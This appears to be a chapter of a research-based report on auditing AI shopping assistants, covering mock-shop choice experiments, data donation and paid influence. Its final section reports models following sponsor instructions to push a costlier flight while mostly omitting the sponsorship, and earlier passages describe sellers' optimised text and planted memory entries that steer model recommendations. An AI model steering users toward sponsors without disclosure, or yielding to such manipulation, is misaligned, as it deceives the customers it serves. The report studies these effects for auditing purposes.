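| Column 1 | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Column 2 | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Column 3 | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| "Sponsored" tag | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
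| "Overall Pick" tag | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| Low-stock tag | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |
| Price (logarithm) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating (per star) | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Number of reviews (logarithm) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

All three models favoured cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would. They also favoured the top row, although the products were shuffled and their positions said nothing about their quality. Given eight identical products, a model unaffected by position would choose each one 12.5% of the time. According to these estimates, Claude would choose the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row 27% of the time. GPT-4.1 would choose the one at the top left 37% of the time. The models favoured different columns, so no single position is best for all of them.

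A statement that an agent considers only price, ratings and reviews would therefore be false for all three models. This is easy to establish because position was randomised and so carried no information about the products.

The "Sponsored" tag lowered a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. But sponsorship usually buys a better position too, and for Claude, being in the top row raises that chance far more than the tag lowers it. The result also applies to a label on a shop's page, not to instructions from the assistant's operator to favour a sponsor. A model could discount the label and still follow such instructions.

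Labels had a much larger effect when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain list of product data, similar to a merchant feed. For GPT-4.1, the "Sponsored" label then cut a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 1.8%, compared with 8.0% in the screenshot. "Overall Pick" raised the same 10% chance to more than 55% for every model. Position still mattered, and for Claude, moving a product from last on the list to first multiplied its odds by 7.5. Because the products were numbered, some of this effect may be a preference for the number 1 rather than for the first position. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) raises the same problem for pictures of labelled shelves, where the order of the labels and the position in the image change together.

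### What the top row is worth

Coefficients are easier to understand as prices. Suppose a machine moves to the top row and its price rises by a factor λ, so that its chance of being chosen stays the same. Then

$$\beta_{\text{row}} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta_{\text{row}}}{\beta_{\text{price}}}\right).$$

For Gemini 2.5 Flash in early August 2025, λ is exp(0.344 / 2.190) = exp(0.157) = 1.17. A machine that cost 250 euros in the bottom row could therefore have cost 17% more, about 292 euros, in the top row without losing sales.

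The researchers repeated the experiment in late September, about seven weeks later. The top-row coefficient was 0.659 and the price coefficient −1.957, which gives exp(0.337) = 1.40, so the same machine could have cost 350 euros. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives 95% intervals of 13–22% for August and 33–47% for September, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of it came from the stronger preference for the top row, which alone would have raised the figure to 35%. Google had not changed the model's name. Claude and GPT-4.1 showed no significant drift over the same weeks.

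An announced update had a larger effect. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top row. One Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, although the researchers had changed only the order of the products.

The largest price equivalents are somewhat doubtful. By the same formula, a place in the top row would offset a 113% higher price in Claude's choices, and "Overall Pick" would offset a 138% higher price in Gemini's. The random factors in the experiment rarely doubled a price, so these figures depend on the pattern continuing beyond the prices that the researchers tested.

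### Products that differ in one respect

Allouah and colleagues also tested the agents on choices with a right answer. They showed them eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. An agent fails if it chooses any of the other seven, so an agent choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

| Failure rate | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
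|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product 1% cheaper | 0.5% | 25.8% | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| One product 10% cheaper | 0.0% | 6.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| One rating 0.1 higher | 28.7% | 71.7% | 15.1% | 0.0% |

A slightly higher rating (say, 4.6 when the other products had 4.5) had little effect on the choices of GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's early shopping agent, Operator. Newer models usually did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better-rated product much more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which failed 6.7% of the time.

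These tests also reveal a weakness of the conditional logit. With GPT-4.1's price coefficient of −1.612, a 1% discount should raise a product's chance of being chosen from 12.5% to only 12.7%. In fact, GPT-4.1 chose the cheaper product about 91% of the time. A tiny price difference largely determines the choice when nothing else differs, but has almost no effect among products with different brands and ratings. No single price weight describes both situations, so a company that discloses one should also say what kinds of choices it comes from.

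In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured price equivalents without a conditional logit. They showed seven AI models pairs of headphones or coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added one sentence of sales talk to one product in each pair. They then raised that product's price in steps of a few percent until the model chose it only half the time, and took the total increase as the sentence's price equivalent.

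This method can separate effects that an ordinary experiment would rank about equally. In six different conditions, the models chose the product with the extra sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were the same, but the price equivalents in those conditions ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. One of the largest was for a sentence that merely rephrased the product's return rate and so gave the model no additional information.

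These figures are all far below the 138% that ACES reports for "Overall Pick". A badge from the shop may be more convincing than a seller's own sentence, but the matched pairs probably also explain part of the gap, since price was almost the only other difference between the two products.

Buecheler and colleagues also point out that balancing positions can hide a model's position bias. If a model always chooses the product on the left and the auditor swaps sides equally often, the model will choose each product half the time. It will appear indifferent between the products, although it has ignored them. The analysis therefore has to include position even when the auditor has randomised it.

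### When the user sets the criterion

The mock shop can also test whether an agent follows the user's own criteria. Strict requirements caused few problems. Allouah and colleagues made requests that only one product could satisfy, such as a fitness watch within a budget of $25 or a pink mousepad. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, in 3.8% of trials. Each kind of requirement had about 100 trials (50 for each of two products), so a model that never failed could still have a true failure rate of up to 3%.

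A preference is harder to check, because it doesn't single out one product. The researchers first added an instruction not to be influenced by a product's position. In a further version, they kept this instruction and added that the user was price sensitive. The table converts the top-row coefficients into price equivalents using the same formula as before. This also makes the prompts easier to compare, because all the coefficients in a conditional logit grow when choices become less random, but their ratios don't.

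| What the top row was worth | No instruction (September) | Ignore position | Ignore position, user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 105% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 75% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 23% | −3% |

Agents told to ignore position were still clearly influenced by it. Allouah and colleagues report no significant change for Claude or GPT-4.1, but Claude's top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, a larger drop than chance would normally produce given their standard errors. Even so, most of the effect remained. Users can't rely on such an instruction and probably can't tell when it has failed.

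The sentence about price worked much better. It made the price coefficient more than three times as large for Claude and Gemini and more than five times as large for GPT-4.1. With it in the prompt, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of being chosen by 81% for Claude, 101% for Gemini and 165% for GPT-4.1. "Overall Pick" lost nearly all its influence on Claude and GPT-4.1. Position still had some effect, but the agents no longer accepted a much higher price for a product in a favoured position.

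The same sentence also made ratings count for less. Before it was added, an extra 0.1 stars offset a 39% higher price in Claude's choices, and afterwards it offset less than 4%. We can't tell whether the user wanted this, because "price sensitive" doesn't specify how much quality someone would give up to save ten euros. An auditor can show that the agent moved in the requested direction, but can judge the size of the change only if the user states the trade-off, for example by accepting a price up to 20 euros higher for a better rating.

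OpenAI's claim that a $30 budget makes ChatGPT focus more on price is of the same type. These results make the claim plausible, but they come from a mock shop, not from ChatGPT itself.

### Sellers who write for the model

So far the product descriptions have stayed fixed. But sellers write them, and retailers already edit their websites to appear more often in AI recommendations, according to Guo, Xu and Zhang's *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026).

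To test the effect of editing product descriptions, Allouah and colleagues picked one product of each kind at random and had a language model rewrite its description, telling it not to invent features. They ran 200 trials before the rewrite and 200 after, with the products in the same shuffled positions. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

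The effects behind these averages vary widely. The eight products and three buyers make 24 combinations, and in 18 of them the new description had no significant effect. In the other six, the gain was between 9 and 24 points. Chance would account for only about one of these six gains, so most of them are probably real. A description that works on one model may do little for another. For example, a new description of a mousepad raised its share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 and by a statistically insignificant 2 points with Gemini.

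A study called CORE found stronger effects with text that the researchers had optimised to raise a product's rank. Across four models and 15 product categories, the added text put the target product in first place 80.3% of the time, according to the University of Illinois' *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations*. The guide advises readers to trust the difference from the starting point but gives only the rates after the change, so the size of the improvement is unclear. CORE's researchers call the figures upper reference points.

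This kind of influence is awkward for an auditor because the company's statement can remain true. Suppose OpenAI says that ChatGPT favours machines that suit the user's needs, and ChatGPT does compare each description with the request. A seller who rewrites a description to fit more requests will then get more recommendations for the same machine, even though ChatGPT applies the stated criterion correctly. An auditor can detect this by changing only the wording of the description, as both studies did. An experiment that varies only prices and ratings would miss the effect, because the conditional logit combines the effects of an unchanging description and the brand in the term $\theta_j$.

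### Newer models

All three models in the main analysis date from 2025, and the researchers left out reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A later poster, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues' *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, applies the design to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and finds the same main patterns. The effect of position still differs from model to model, the "Sponsored" tag lowers a product's chance of being chosen, and the platform's endorsement raises it considerably. Rewritten descriptions can still win market share. The poster gives no coefficients, so readers can't tell from it whether the biases shrank.

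Buecheler and colleagues' experiment is from October 2026, but most of the models they tested were older, such as GPT-4o. They also tested Jev, which returns a probability for each choice instead of writing text. Most of the sales talk had little effect on Jev, but strong claims about how many customers had bought a product still affected it. These effects therefore don't come only from writing an answer word by word.

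### Who chooses the options

ACES ends with a purchase, and *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) accordingly describes its agent as the final decision maker. An assistant that only gives advice usually names several products and leaves the choice to the user. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* models such a shortlist with the Plackett–Luce formula, which extends the logit from one choice to a ranking. Each product has a weight $w$, and the assistant fills the list from the top, choosing among the remaining products in proportion to their weights:

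$$P(i_1, i_2, \dots, i_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_{i_k}}{\sum_{j \text{ not yet placed}} w_j}.$$

If three espresso machines have selection weights of 4, 2 and 1, the chance that a shortlist has the first machine at the top and the second next is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. An auditor could estimate the weights from recorded shortlists and learn more from each answer than from a single purchase.

An auditor who knew the weights would still not know what shoppers do with the list. In Guo and colleagues' theoretical model, some shoppers would buy the best machine if they compared it with a poor one, but buy the second-best when an assistant shows them the top two. The price difference stands out more in the second pair, and these shoppers can lose more in quality than they save, even though the assistant has ranked every machine correctly.

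A more serious limit is that the auditor decides which products are in the mock shop, whereas ChatGPT assembles its own options. If *S* is a possible set of options, a machine's overall chance of being recommended is

$$P(j) = \sum_S P(S)\, P(j \mid S).$$

The mock shop measures $P(j \mid S)$ for sets that the auditor put together. Suppose machine A wins 60% of the time when it is among the options, but ChatGPT considers it for only 10% of relevant questions. Machine B wins 20% of the time, and ChatGPT considers it for 90% of them. Users will see A recommended in 6% of answers and B in 18%, although A does much better in the experiment.

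Open-ended questions do include this first stage. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions about ten topics, such as running shoes and hotel chains, without offering any options. Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American brands and places, whichever type of customer the question suited. For example, when asked which airlines were best known for punctuality, GPT listed three American airlines and two Japanese ones. A mock shop that displays eight products can't reveal that a model would never have named a European brand unprompted. But without randomisation, the cause of the preference is unclear. An American brand may appear often because it is better, because it is well known to English speakers or because the model gives weight to its origin.

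The technology publication Latent Space asked recent models for recommendations in 161 categories. In 28 of these, one product was the dominant first choice across all the models. Models also tended to recommend their own maker's coding tool, with some exceptions. An auditor could test whether the maker's name causes this preference by putting the same tools in a mock shop, swapping their makers' names, and checking whether the preference moves with the name.

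Auditors can also run randomised experiments on real shops. ABxLab, a system from the MIT Media Lab, sits between an AI agent and any existing website and changes prices, ratings or other details before the agent sees them. The products and page design are real, while the auditor controls what varies. This requires access to the agent's connection, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT because it fetches pages through OpenAI's servers. A cooperating merchant could vary its own prices at random and record whether ChatGPT's recommendations change in response, but the experiment would cover only that merchant's products.

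## Conversations donated by real users

In a data donation, real users give researchers copies of their own conversations or browsing records. Donations provide data on real people and their histories, which simulated users and mock shops can't. Apart from OpenAI, only users have a record of what ChatGPT has told them.

### Three ways to collect them

The first way relies on legal rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. Article 20, on portability, lets them receive the data they provided in a machine-readable format and pass it on. In practice, a donor presses an export button, which OpenAI also offers outside Europe. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 300 people this way, half of whom lived in the United States.

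Volunteers can install a browser extension that records pages as they appear and can also read the data that the company's server sends to the page. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) extracts ChatGPT's search queries, the pages they returned and the final citations from this data. Volunteers need good reasons to trust an extension, though. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites a report by KOI Research that extensions marketed for privacy had sold 8 million users' AI conversations.

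In an opt-in panel, people let a research company record their browsing for months, and some panels now record AI conversations as well.

| Route | What it records | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exported files | Months or years of past conversations | Advertisements, the look of the screen, what the user did next |
| Browser extension | The page as the user saw it, including ads | Anything before installation, and use of the phone app |
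| Opt-in panel | Conversations and later web visits | Purchases, and activity on devices outside the panel |

### One donation, step by step

Users give consent before they donate their conversations. The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) stated that participants could withdraw at any time, but that the researchers could not delete a history once it was donated, because they kept no link between the person and the file. This protects donors' anonymity.

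The donor then requests the export. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, this can take up to seven days, and the download link from the settings page expires 24 hours after it arrives. Karnam's team paid $2 for a survey, $5 for the conversations and up to $5 more for other files.

Next, software removes personal details, ideally before the file leaves the donor's computer. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes a script that strips names and email addresses on the donor's machine. The study's 202,590 conversations came from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) uses the same donations but reports that the redaction took place when the files arrived. Both accounts may be true, since redaction could happen in two stages, but a donor would want to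 know whether the researchers' server ever received the original text.

After users upload their conversations, a language model usually codes them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used GPT-4o-mini to sort messages by purpose, giving it the five preceding exchanges as context. In a check of 100 messages, its labels matched a human's 82% of the time. Coding with a language model can send private text to another company. Zaman and Hoque avoided this by running an open model on their own computers.

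Donors can do the counting themselves. In *GPTFootprint* (2025), participants loaded their history into an online notebook, ran a program that counted their questions, and reported only the totals. A similar program could count how often ChatGPT recommended each brand of espresso machine, but researchers could not check the counts for mistakes because they would not have the conversations.

### What the exported files contain

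ChatGPT's export is more useful to an auditor than Gemini's. The table draws on the companies' instructions and on field lists that outsiders have compiled from real exports, so a blank cell may mean only that nobody has documented the field.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers, with times | Yes | Yes |
| Model | A label on each message, if present | None listed |
| Search queries and addresses of retrieved pages | Yes, for many answers that used web search | None listed |
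| Custom instructions | Yes | None listed |
| Memory | Updates made during a conversation | None listed |
| Company's system prompt | No usable text | None listed |
| Advertisements | None listed | None listed |

Portable AI Memory, a project that converts exports into a common format, lists a model label among the export fields in *OpenAI / ChatGPT* (February 2026). The label is only a name, such as GPT-4o, so it doesn't record updates made under that name. *Data models*, a developer's notes on the export files, lists custom instructions and search results.

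The retrieved pages are the most valuable part of a donated conversation. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, recovered them from the histories of 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When ChatGPT searched and the export contained its queries, it made an average of 3.07 queries per question and got back about 43 addresses. If an assistant recommended an espresso machine based on a blogger's paid review but didn't cite it, the export may therefore still contain the review's address. The page may have changed by the time the auditor opens it.

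The system prompt is harder to obtain. Amani and colleagues had to run their experiments with copies that other people had extracted from ChatGPT and published online. Donors could supply some of the missing data on advertisements, since OpenAI lets people on ad-supported plans use their settings to view the ads they have seen. A record of the ads an account received is arguably personal data too, so a donor in the EU could ask for it under Article 15.

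ChatGPT's export cannot restore deleted chats, and users of Business and Enterprise accounts cannot export their own data. Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* explains that Gemini chats are under "My Activity", while the box labelled "Gemini" covers only custom assistants. A donor who ticks only "Gemini" will therefore send a file without any conversations. According to Portable AI Memory's *Google / Gemini*, the "My Activity" file is a log of single exchanges, which researchers have to reassemble into conversations.

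Workplace administrators can export draft responses that ordinary Gemini users don't get. Google's *Export Gemini data* states that Gemini drafts three responses to each prompt and displays one by default, and that the administrator's export includes all three. An auditor could use the drafts to measure how much Gemini's recommendations vary for the same person at the same moment.

### From search engines to chatbots

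Researchers first used data donation to study other online services. Before the 2017 German election, the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch asked volunteers to install a browser extension that searched Google for politicians and parties at fixed times. Mozilla later collected reports from YouTube viewers about recommendations they regretted, and the news organisation The Markup paid a panel of Facebook users to share what appeared in their feeds. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected political ads.

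A company can't lawfully shut down the right of access in the same way, but it can comply badly. *Fulfilling data access obligations* (2024) points to growing evidence that platforms do not meet their duties. Few people use the right. Hase, in *Data Donation Studies*, cites a Swiss survey in which only 8% of online panel members had tried to request their data.

The chatbot studies of 2025 and 2026 mostly examine health, memory and web search, but some of their results bear on product advice. Amani's team found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the pages returned to ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from those returned to Claude. The donors asked each assistant different questions, but that could hardly explain why two of the web's largest sites never came up in Claude's searches. Praise on Reddit would probably help a manufacturer more in ChatGPT than in Claude.

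Karnam and colleagues studied how far users, rather than ChatGPT, direct their conversations. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period their data covers. Someone who asks about espresso machines and also buys a grinder may have bought the grinder because ChatGPT suggested it.

### Public collections of conversations

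Auditors who don't want to recruit donors can use public collections. The shopping audit of simulated users also took its questions from these. WildChat contains conversations with a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's models, and users agreed that their conversations would become public. According to *RAW* (2026), the release includes the time, the exact model and a scrambled form of each user's internet address. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations from a demonstration site where people could try 25 models. It has no times or user identifiers, so auditors can't use it to follow one person or compare months.

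Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, used the Internet Archive to find 142,808 conversations that people had shared through public links. Of these, 102,740 are from ChatGPT and only 946 are from Claude. The conversations took place in the companies' own apps. The team could extract source citations from the shared Perplexity and Grok pages, but not from the ChatGPT pages.

All three collections leave out most of the people an auditor would want to study. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M have no users of ChatGPT's own app, so an auditor cannot use them to study the effects of its memory, shopping features or ads. ShareChat leaves out people who keep their conversations private, and presumably most conversations about money or illness. Regular users are also scarce. Karnam's team found that nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users had a single conversation, and only 837 met the team's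 requirements of 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

Shopping questions are rare in any general collection. *Commercial Intent in Human–AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reported that 41,800 of the 725,219 records in a private collection, or 5.76%, were labelled commercial, though nobody had checked the labels. Karnam's 300 donors had an average of 461 conversations each, over about two years. If 2% of these sought product advice, as in OpenAI's usage study, each donor contributed about nine such conversations, and all 300 together would supply roughly 2,800. Because these would cover products as varied as phones and dog costumes, an auditor interested only in espresso machines might find just a handful.

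### What people do after a recommendation

Two panel studies from 2026 follow shoppers after the conversation ends. Both are by Michael Iannelli and Alan Ai, who work for Scrunch AI, a company that produces reports on such customer journeys. The panel covers two English-speaking markets.

In the earlier study, Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, looked at people who had shown no recent interest in a brand before ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini recommended it. They compared each person's behaviour in the following week with the same person's behaviour in three earlier weeks:

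$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(0) - \frac{Y_i(-14)+Y_i(-21)+Y_i(-28)}{3}\right].$$

Here $Y_i(d)$ is 1 if the person took a given action, such as searching for the brand, in the seven days starting *d* days from the answer, and 0 otherwise. *N* is the number of recommendations.

| Within seven days | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Rise in points (95% interval) | Rise after a neutral mention |
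|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 (3.1–5.5) | 1.8 |
| Visit to the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 (1.4–3.5) | 1.1 |
| Visit to the brand's page at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 (0.3–1.7) | 0.3 |

People who ask about coffee machines are probably about to look at coffee machines anyway, so Iannelli and Ai also tracked competing brands that the same answers had not named. Searches for those brands rose by only 0.6 points. General interest in the product is therefore unlikely to explain the rise for named brands, but a shopper might already have had one brand in mind, and only a randomised experiment could rule that out.

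The later study, Iannelli and Ai's *Straight to the Product* (2026), tracks visits to specific products at twenty large online retailers. Among people who hadn't visited the shop in the past week, visits to the recommended product within a day rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers. On days when these people opened any product page at the shop, 44% viewed a product from their own answer. When the researchers substituted a similar answer given to someone else, the match fell to 1.5%, so product popularity alone doesn't explain the result. Shoppers had mentioned only 8% of the matched products earlier in their own messages.

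A shop that judged ChatGPT's influence by clicks on its links would greatly underestimate it. After an answer that recommended a product or shop, 89% of visits showed no sign of the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search.

Both papers withhold the size of the panel as commercially sensitive. The published interval for the 2.0-point rise, 1.7 to 2.4, is roughly what 6,000 independent answers would produce, so the sample is not tiny. But readers can't work out how many people gave those answers, and they can't rerun the analysis. Neither study recorded purchases.

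These results make it more important to know how an assistant chooses products, but they don't show how it does so. A company could measure the effect of its assistant's recommendations by randomising which of several suitable products the assistant names.

### Memory and personal context

When ChatGPT saved a memory about a user during a conversation, the export recorded a message to an internal tool called "bio", which researchers can trace back to the user's message that prompted it. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, found 2,050 such entries in the histories of 80 donors, 96% of them saved without an explicit request. The team identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so it may have missed some, but Zaman and Hoque also got a figure above 95% after allowing for misspellings and several languages.

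Dash's team judged that 84% of the memories came directly from what the user had said. The rest might lead an assistant to apply a criterion the user never set. Memories may also become harder for auditors to trace, because OpenAI now has a background process called "dreaming" that updates them using many conversations at once. Such an update may not be traceable to any single message.

Earlier messages in a conversation also affect what an assistant searches for. Donated ChatGPT conversations averaged six exchanges, compared with 2.6 among WildChat's regular users. Amani's team traced 30% of the terms in an assistant's first search query to the user's latest message and 80% to the conversation's history (one term can come from both). If a shopper mentioned a tiny kitchen earlier, ChatGPT may therefore search for compact machines, and an auditor who submits only the shopper's final question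 will get different pages.

Personal context can also change whether advice is good. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a language model to judge ChatGPT's health answers twice, first alone and then with what the same user had revealed in earlier conversations. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. About one in four conversations that had seemed safe were rated unsafe for the person asking. No clinician checked the model's ratings. Context matters in shopping too, since a large espresso machine that is an excellent recommendation for most people may be useless to someone with a tiny kitchen.

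None of this proves that memory changed the recommendation. The evidence is better for stated identity, though it comes from medicine. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe a study by Omar, Soffer and others, who varied patients' social and demographic details across more than 1.7 million model outputs while keeping the clinical facts the same. Identity alone changed the models' recommendations on urgency, tests and referrals. For products, *ChatGPT's personal memory affects everything in responses* (Metehan, 2025) reports that memory makes ChatGPT cite different sources for the same question. However, this is a search marketer's blog post, and ChatGPT's citations vary between repeats even without memory. Some companies evidently think memory matters, because they have tried to plant favourable entries about themselves in assistants' memory.

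### Who donates and what they reveal

Donors select themselves, and researchers then narrow the sample further. Karnam's 300 donors came from a paid-survey site; 61% were men, and only four were 65 or older. Requiring 100 conversations from each donor excluded occasional users, who may trust a recommendation more or less than regular users do. Weighting the sample by age and sex would not correct for a difference between people who are willing to donate their conversations and people who aren't.

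One advantage of donors over panel members is that they wrote most of their messages before hearing of the study, so they weren't performing for researchers. But donors can delete embarrassing chats before exporting the rest.

Donated conversations often contain sensitive information. Zaman and Hoque classified 21.31% of the conversations they studied as containing personal health data. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined 12,112 memory entries from 766 users and found that some contained other people's personal information. Donors can't really consent to sharing that information on those people's behalf.

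For these reasons, researchers rarely publish donated conversations. Amani and colleagues released their code with invented sample data and will delete the donations within three years of finishing the study. If OpenAI disputed such an audit, anyone else would find it difficult to check who was right.

Even a perfect sample would not show how ChatGPT would have answered the same person in other circumstances. Suppose it recommends machines that cost 100 euros more to donors who describe themselves as doctors than to students. ChatGPT may have inferred that doctors are rich, or the doctors may have asked for better machines.

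### Replaying a question with one detail changed

Auditors can supply the missing answer themselves by submitting a donated question again in two versions that differ in one detail. In the notation used earlier for a recommendation *r*, with question *q* and history *h*, the effect for donor *i* is

$$\Delta_i = P(r \mid q_i, h_i) - P(r \mid q_i, h_i'),$$

where $h_i'$ is the same history with, say, "doctor" changed to "student". The system prompt and model version have to be the same on both sides, and the assistant searches the web afresh each time.

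The auditor cannot use the donated answer as one side of the comparison, because it may be a year old, and the model, the prices and the machines on sale will have changed since. The auditor has to generate both sets of answers now, in random order.

Suppose ChatGPT recommends a machine costing over 250 euros in 12 of 20 answers to the doctor and 5 of 20 answers to the student. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29. With 100 donated questions, each asked 20 times per version for a total of 4,000 answers, the margin of error for the average difference would shrink to about 3 points. That margin would apply only to those 100 questions, not to shoppers in general.

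Amani's team has already used a simple form of this method. It submitted 1,000 donated questions to OpenAI's models through the API and changed only the instructions on when to search the web. The model o4-mini searched for 634 of the questions with its own instructions and 478 with those written for GPT-5.3. The questions were the same, so differences between users could not explain the drop.

That experiment used only the first message of each conversation and excluded any that contained personal information. These precautions protect donors but remove the context that makes donations worth collecting. An auditor could instead replace personal details with invented ones of the same kind, such as another city of similar size. Long conversations are also hard to replay, because if the assistant gives a new answer, the user's next recorded message may no longer make sense. Through the API,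 the auditor can supply the whole recorded conversation and request only the last reply, but the ChatGPT website has no such option.

Donors could also run the test on their own accounts, without sharing their histories. They would ask the same question once in an ordinary chat and once in a temporary chat, which does not use memory. Temporary chats also show no ads, so the comparison could not show whether ads affect answers. ChatGPT may remember an ordinary chat about espresso machines when the donor asks again, so each donor should ask in an ordinary chat only once. The auditor would then need hundreds of donors instead of hundreds of repeats.

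## Testing whether payment changes the answer

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. To refute this, an auditor would have to show that ChatGPT names a brand more often, places it higher or describes it more favorably because the brand advertises. The auditor would need to compare ChatGPT's answers with those it would have given if the same brand had not advertised, and nobody can observe those directly.

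Since the promise covers only ads, an auditor first has to decide which kind of payment to test.

### Where money can enter

| Route | Who pays whom | Would an effect on the answer break OpenAI's promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ad beside the answer | An advertiser pays the assistant's maker | Yes |
| Instruction in the system prompt | A sponsor pays the operator | Yes, if OpenAI gave the instruction for its advertisers |
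| Licensing deal | The assistant's maker pays a publisher | No |
| Checkout commission | A merchant pays the assistant's maker | No |
| Ad inside a tool that an agent calls | An advertiser pays the tool's operator | Unclear, since OpenAI did not sell the ad |

Google puts ads closer to the answer than OpenAI does. They can appear above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, announced sponsored placements in August 2025. Elon Musk described them as a way to "pay to appear in suggestions from Grok", according to an overview of chatbot ads by Chris Ungureanu. If Grok works that way, an audit that found that payment affects its suggestions would only confirm what Musk had announced.

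In a licensing deal, the assistant's maker pays the publisher. Ungureanu reports that the AI search company Perplexity pays publishers 80% of the revenue from a subscription called Comet Plus, out of a pool of $42.5 million. The company may prefer content it has already paid for, even though the publisher hasn't bought a recommendation. If that content includes a review site that favours one espresso machine, the machine's manufacturer benefits without paying anyone.

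Commissions can create a bias even if every merchant pays the same rate. In an interview quoted by DesignRush, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested charging a 2% fee on purchases made through ChatGPT's research tool, but said OpenAI was "never going to take money to change placement". A 2% fee brings in 5 euros on a 250-euro machine and 12 euros on a 600-euro one. OpenAI would therefore earn more by recommending expensive machines, even though no merchant had paid for a better position.

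### Models told to favour a sponsor

An operator that wants to sell influence only has to add a sentence to the system prompt. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a sentence on 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

Each model played a travel assistant on a booking site. In the system prompt, the researchers asked it to prioritise flights from three sponsoring airlines, which they picked at random for each trial so that a model's bias for or against particular airlines would not distort the results. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model could recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other but was otherwise similar. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

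Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table shows five of the newer models. Its last two columns come from a second experiment, in which the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. The ranges cover rich and poor customers and the different reasoning settings.

| | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight unasked | Left out the sponsorship when bringing it up |
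|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% |

(The paper's text gives lower figures for Claude in the middle column, 28% for poor customers and 50% for rich ones.)

Averaged over all models and conditions, 65% of the answers that brought up a sponsored flight didn't mention the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues call this concealment, but their system prompts did not ask the models either to disclose the sponsorship or to hide it, so the omissions may not have been deliberate, though the customer is equally uninformed either way. The answers left out the price in 21% of cases. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so fact-checking the answers would not have exposed the influence.

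The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed wealthy (64.1% of the time) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%). The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. It was also large for Gemini 3 Pro, although the paper gives its rate for poor customers as 27% in one place and 0% in another.

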